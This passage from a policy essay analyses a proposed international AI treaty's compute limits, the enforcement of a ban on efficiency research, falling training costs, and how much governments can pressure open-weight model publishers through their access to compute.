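The treaty is mainly meant to prevent an AI far more capable than people, but its limits would also affect small groups. The last limit would stop the engineers from renting 1,000 chips in secret. With 16 chips, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take five years at the working speed assumed for an H100. Scher and colleagues assume faster arithmetic, which would cut that to about two years.

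The limit on further training is less strict than it looks. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, or between 3 × 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP at the low speeds typical of such training. A run of that size would need approval but would probably be legal. The engineers' small fine-tuning job would be thousands of times below even the monitoring threshold.

Efficiency gains would soon make the limits on unmonitored clusters obsolete. Scher and colleagues calculate that if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored must shrink at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and one after two and a half. At the 20-fold rate that Scher expected a month later in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, the limit would reach a single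 chip in 11 months.

A limit that low would put ordinary people's computers under surveillance. Bernardi and colleagues consider that impractical and undesirable, and Scher and colleagues agree that it would be wrong. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes AI more capable or its training more efficient. In the formula, the treaty would hold U down to 16 chips and is meant to keep C from falling.

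That ban may be the hardest part to enforce. Scher and colleagues think it could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But a single secret discovery could undo years of tightening. They cite an estimate that the switch to transformers cut required compute 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of normal progress in one step. Barnett adds that restricting human researchers would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research, and considers past algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

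The treaty's procedure for lowering limits could also fail to keep up as training gets cheaper. Its director-general could lower a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but only for 30 days. Keeping it lower after that would require both the United States and China to agree. If they didn't, the limit would return to its old level.

Supporters of such limits often cite nuclear weapons, which governments have controlled for decades at great cost. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* replies that those controls were somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Training compute is a similar bottleneck only as long as dangerous models need a lot of it.

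Barnett also suggests a more modest step, that governments could now limit small buyers' purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent from large clouds instead. This would slow the growth of U by keeping more chips where governments can find them, but it wouldn't slow the fall in C.

### Once the parameters are public

Some critics think governments are already putting pressure on the wrong targets. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that capable models no longer need a connection to a large data centre, so nobody can detect their misuse for weapons of mass destruction, keep their safeguards in place or check what people use them for. It concludes that an approach modelled on nuclear inspections is no longer enough.

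For models that people have already downloaded, it is largely true that pressure on providers loses force as the models get cheaper. That pressure can still make it harder to run thousands of agents for months, but it can't stop someone from asking a model a few questions on two rented servers.

The argument is weaker for capabilities that no public model has yet. Someone has to train the next open-weight model before anyone can download it. That usually takes a large cluster and an identifiable company, which is much easier to pressure than a hidden group. Providers can already cut off a customer. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Amazon's cloud business, which stopped serving the social network Parler in 2021 after the attack on the US Capitol. Toner makes a similar distinction about chip export controls, which can't stop someone from putting eight GPUs in a basement but could limit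 how many companies can build the largest clusters.

A government that wants to prevent a dangerous release could therefore pressure the publisher through its access to compute. But most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster. The US government can restrict these companies' future chip purchases, but only the Chinese government can order them to stop using the chips they already have.

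The number of possible publishers is also growing. Arcee AI, a small company, used about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train Trinity Large. If C is 5 × 10^24 FLOP and falls threefold a year, it will be about 15 months before a training run of that size can match the worrying models of 2025, or about seven months if C falls tenfold a year.
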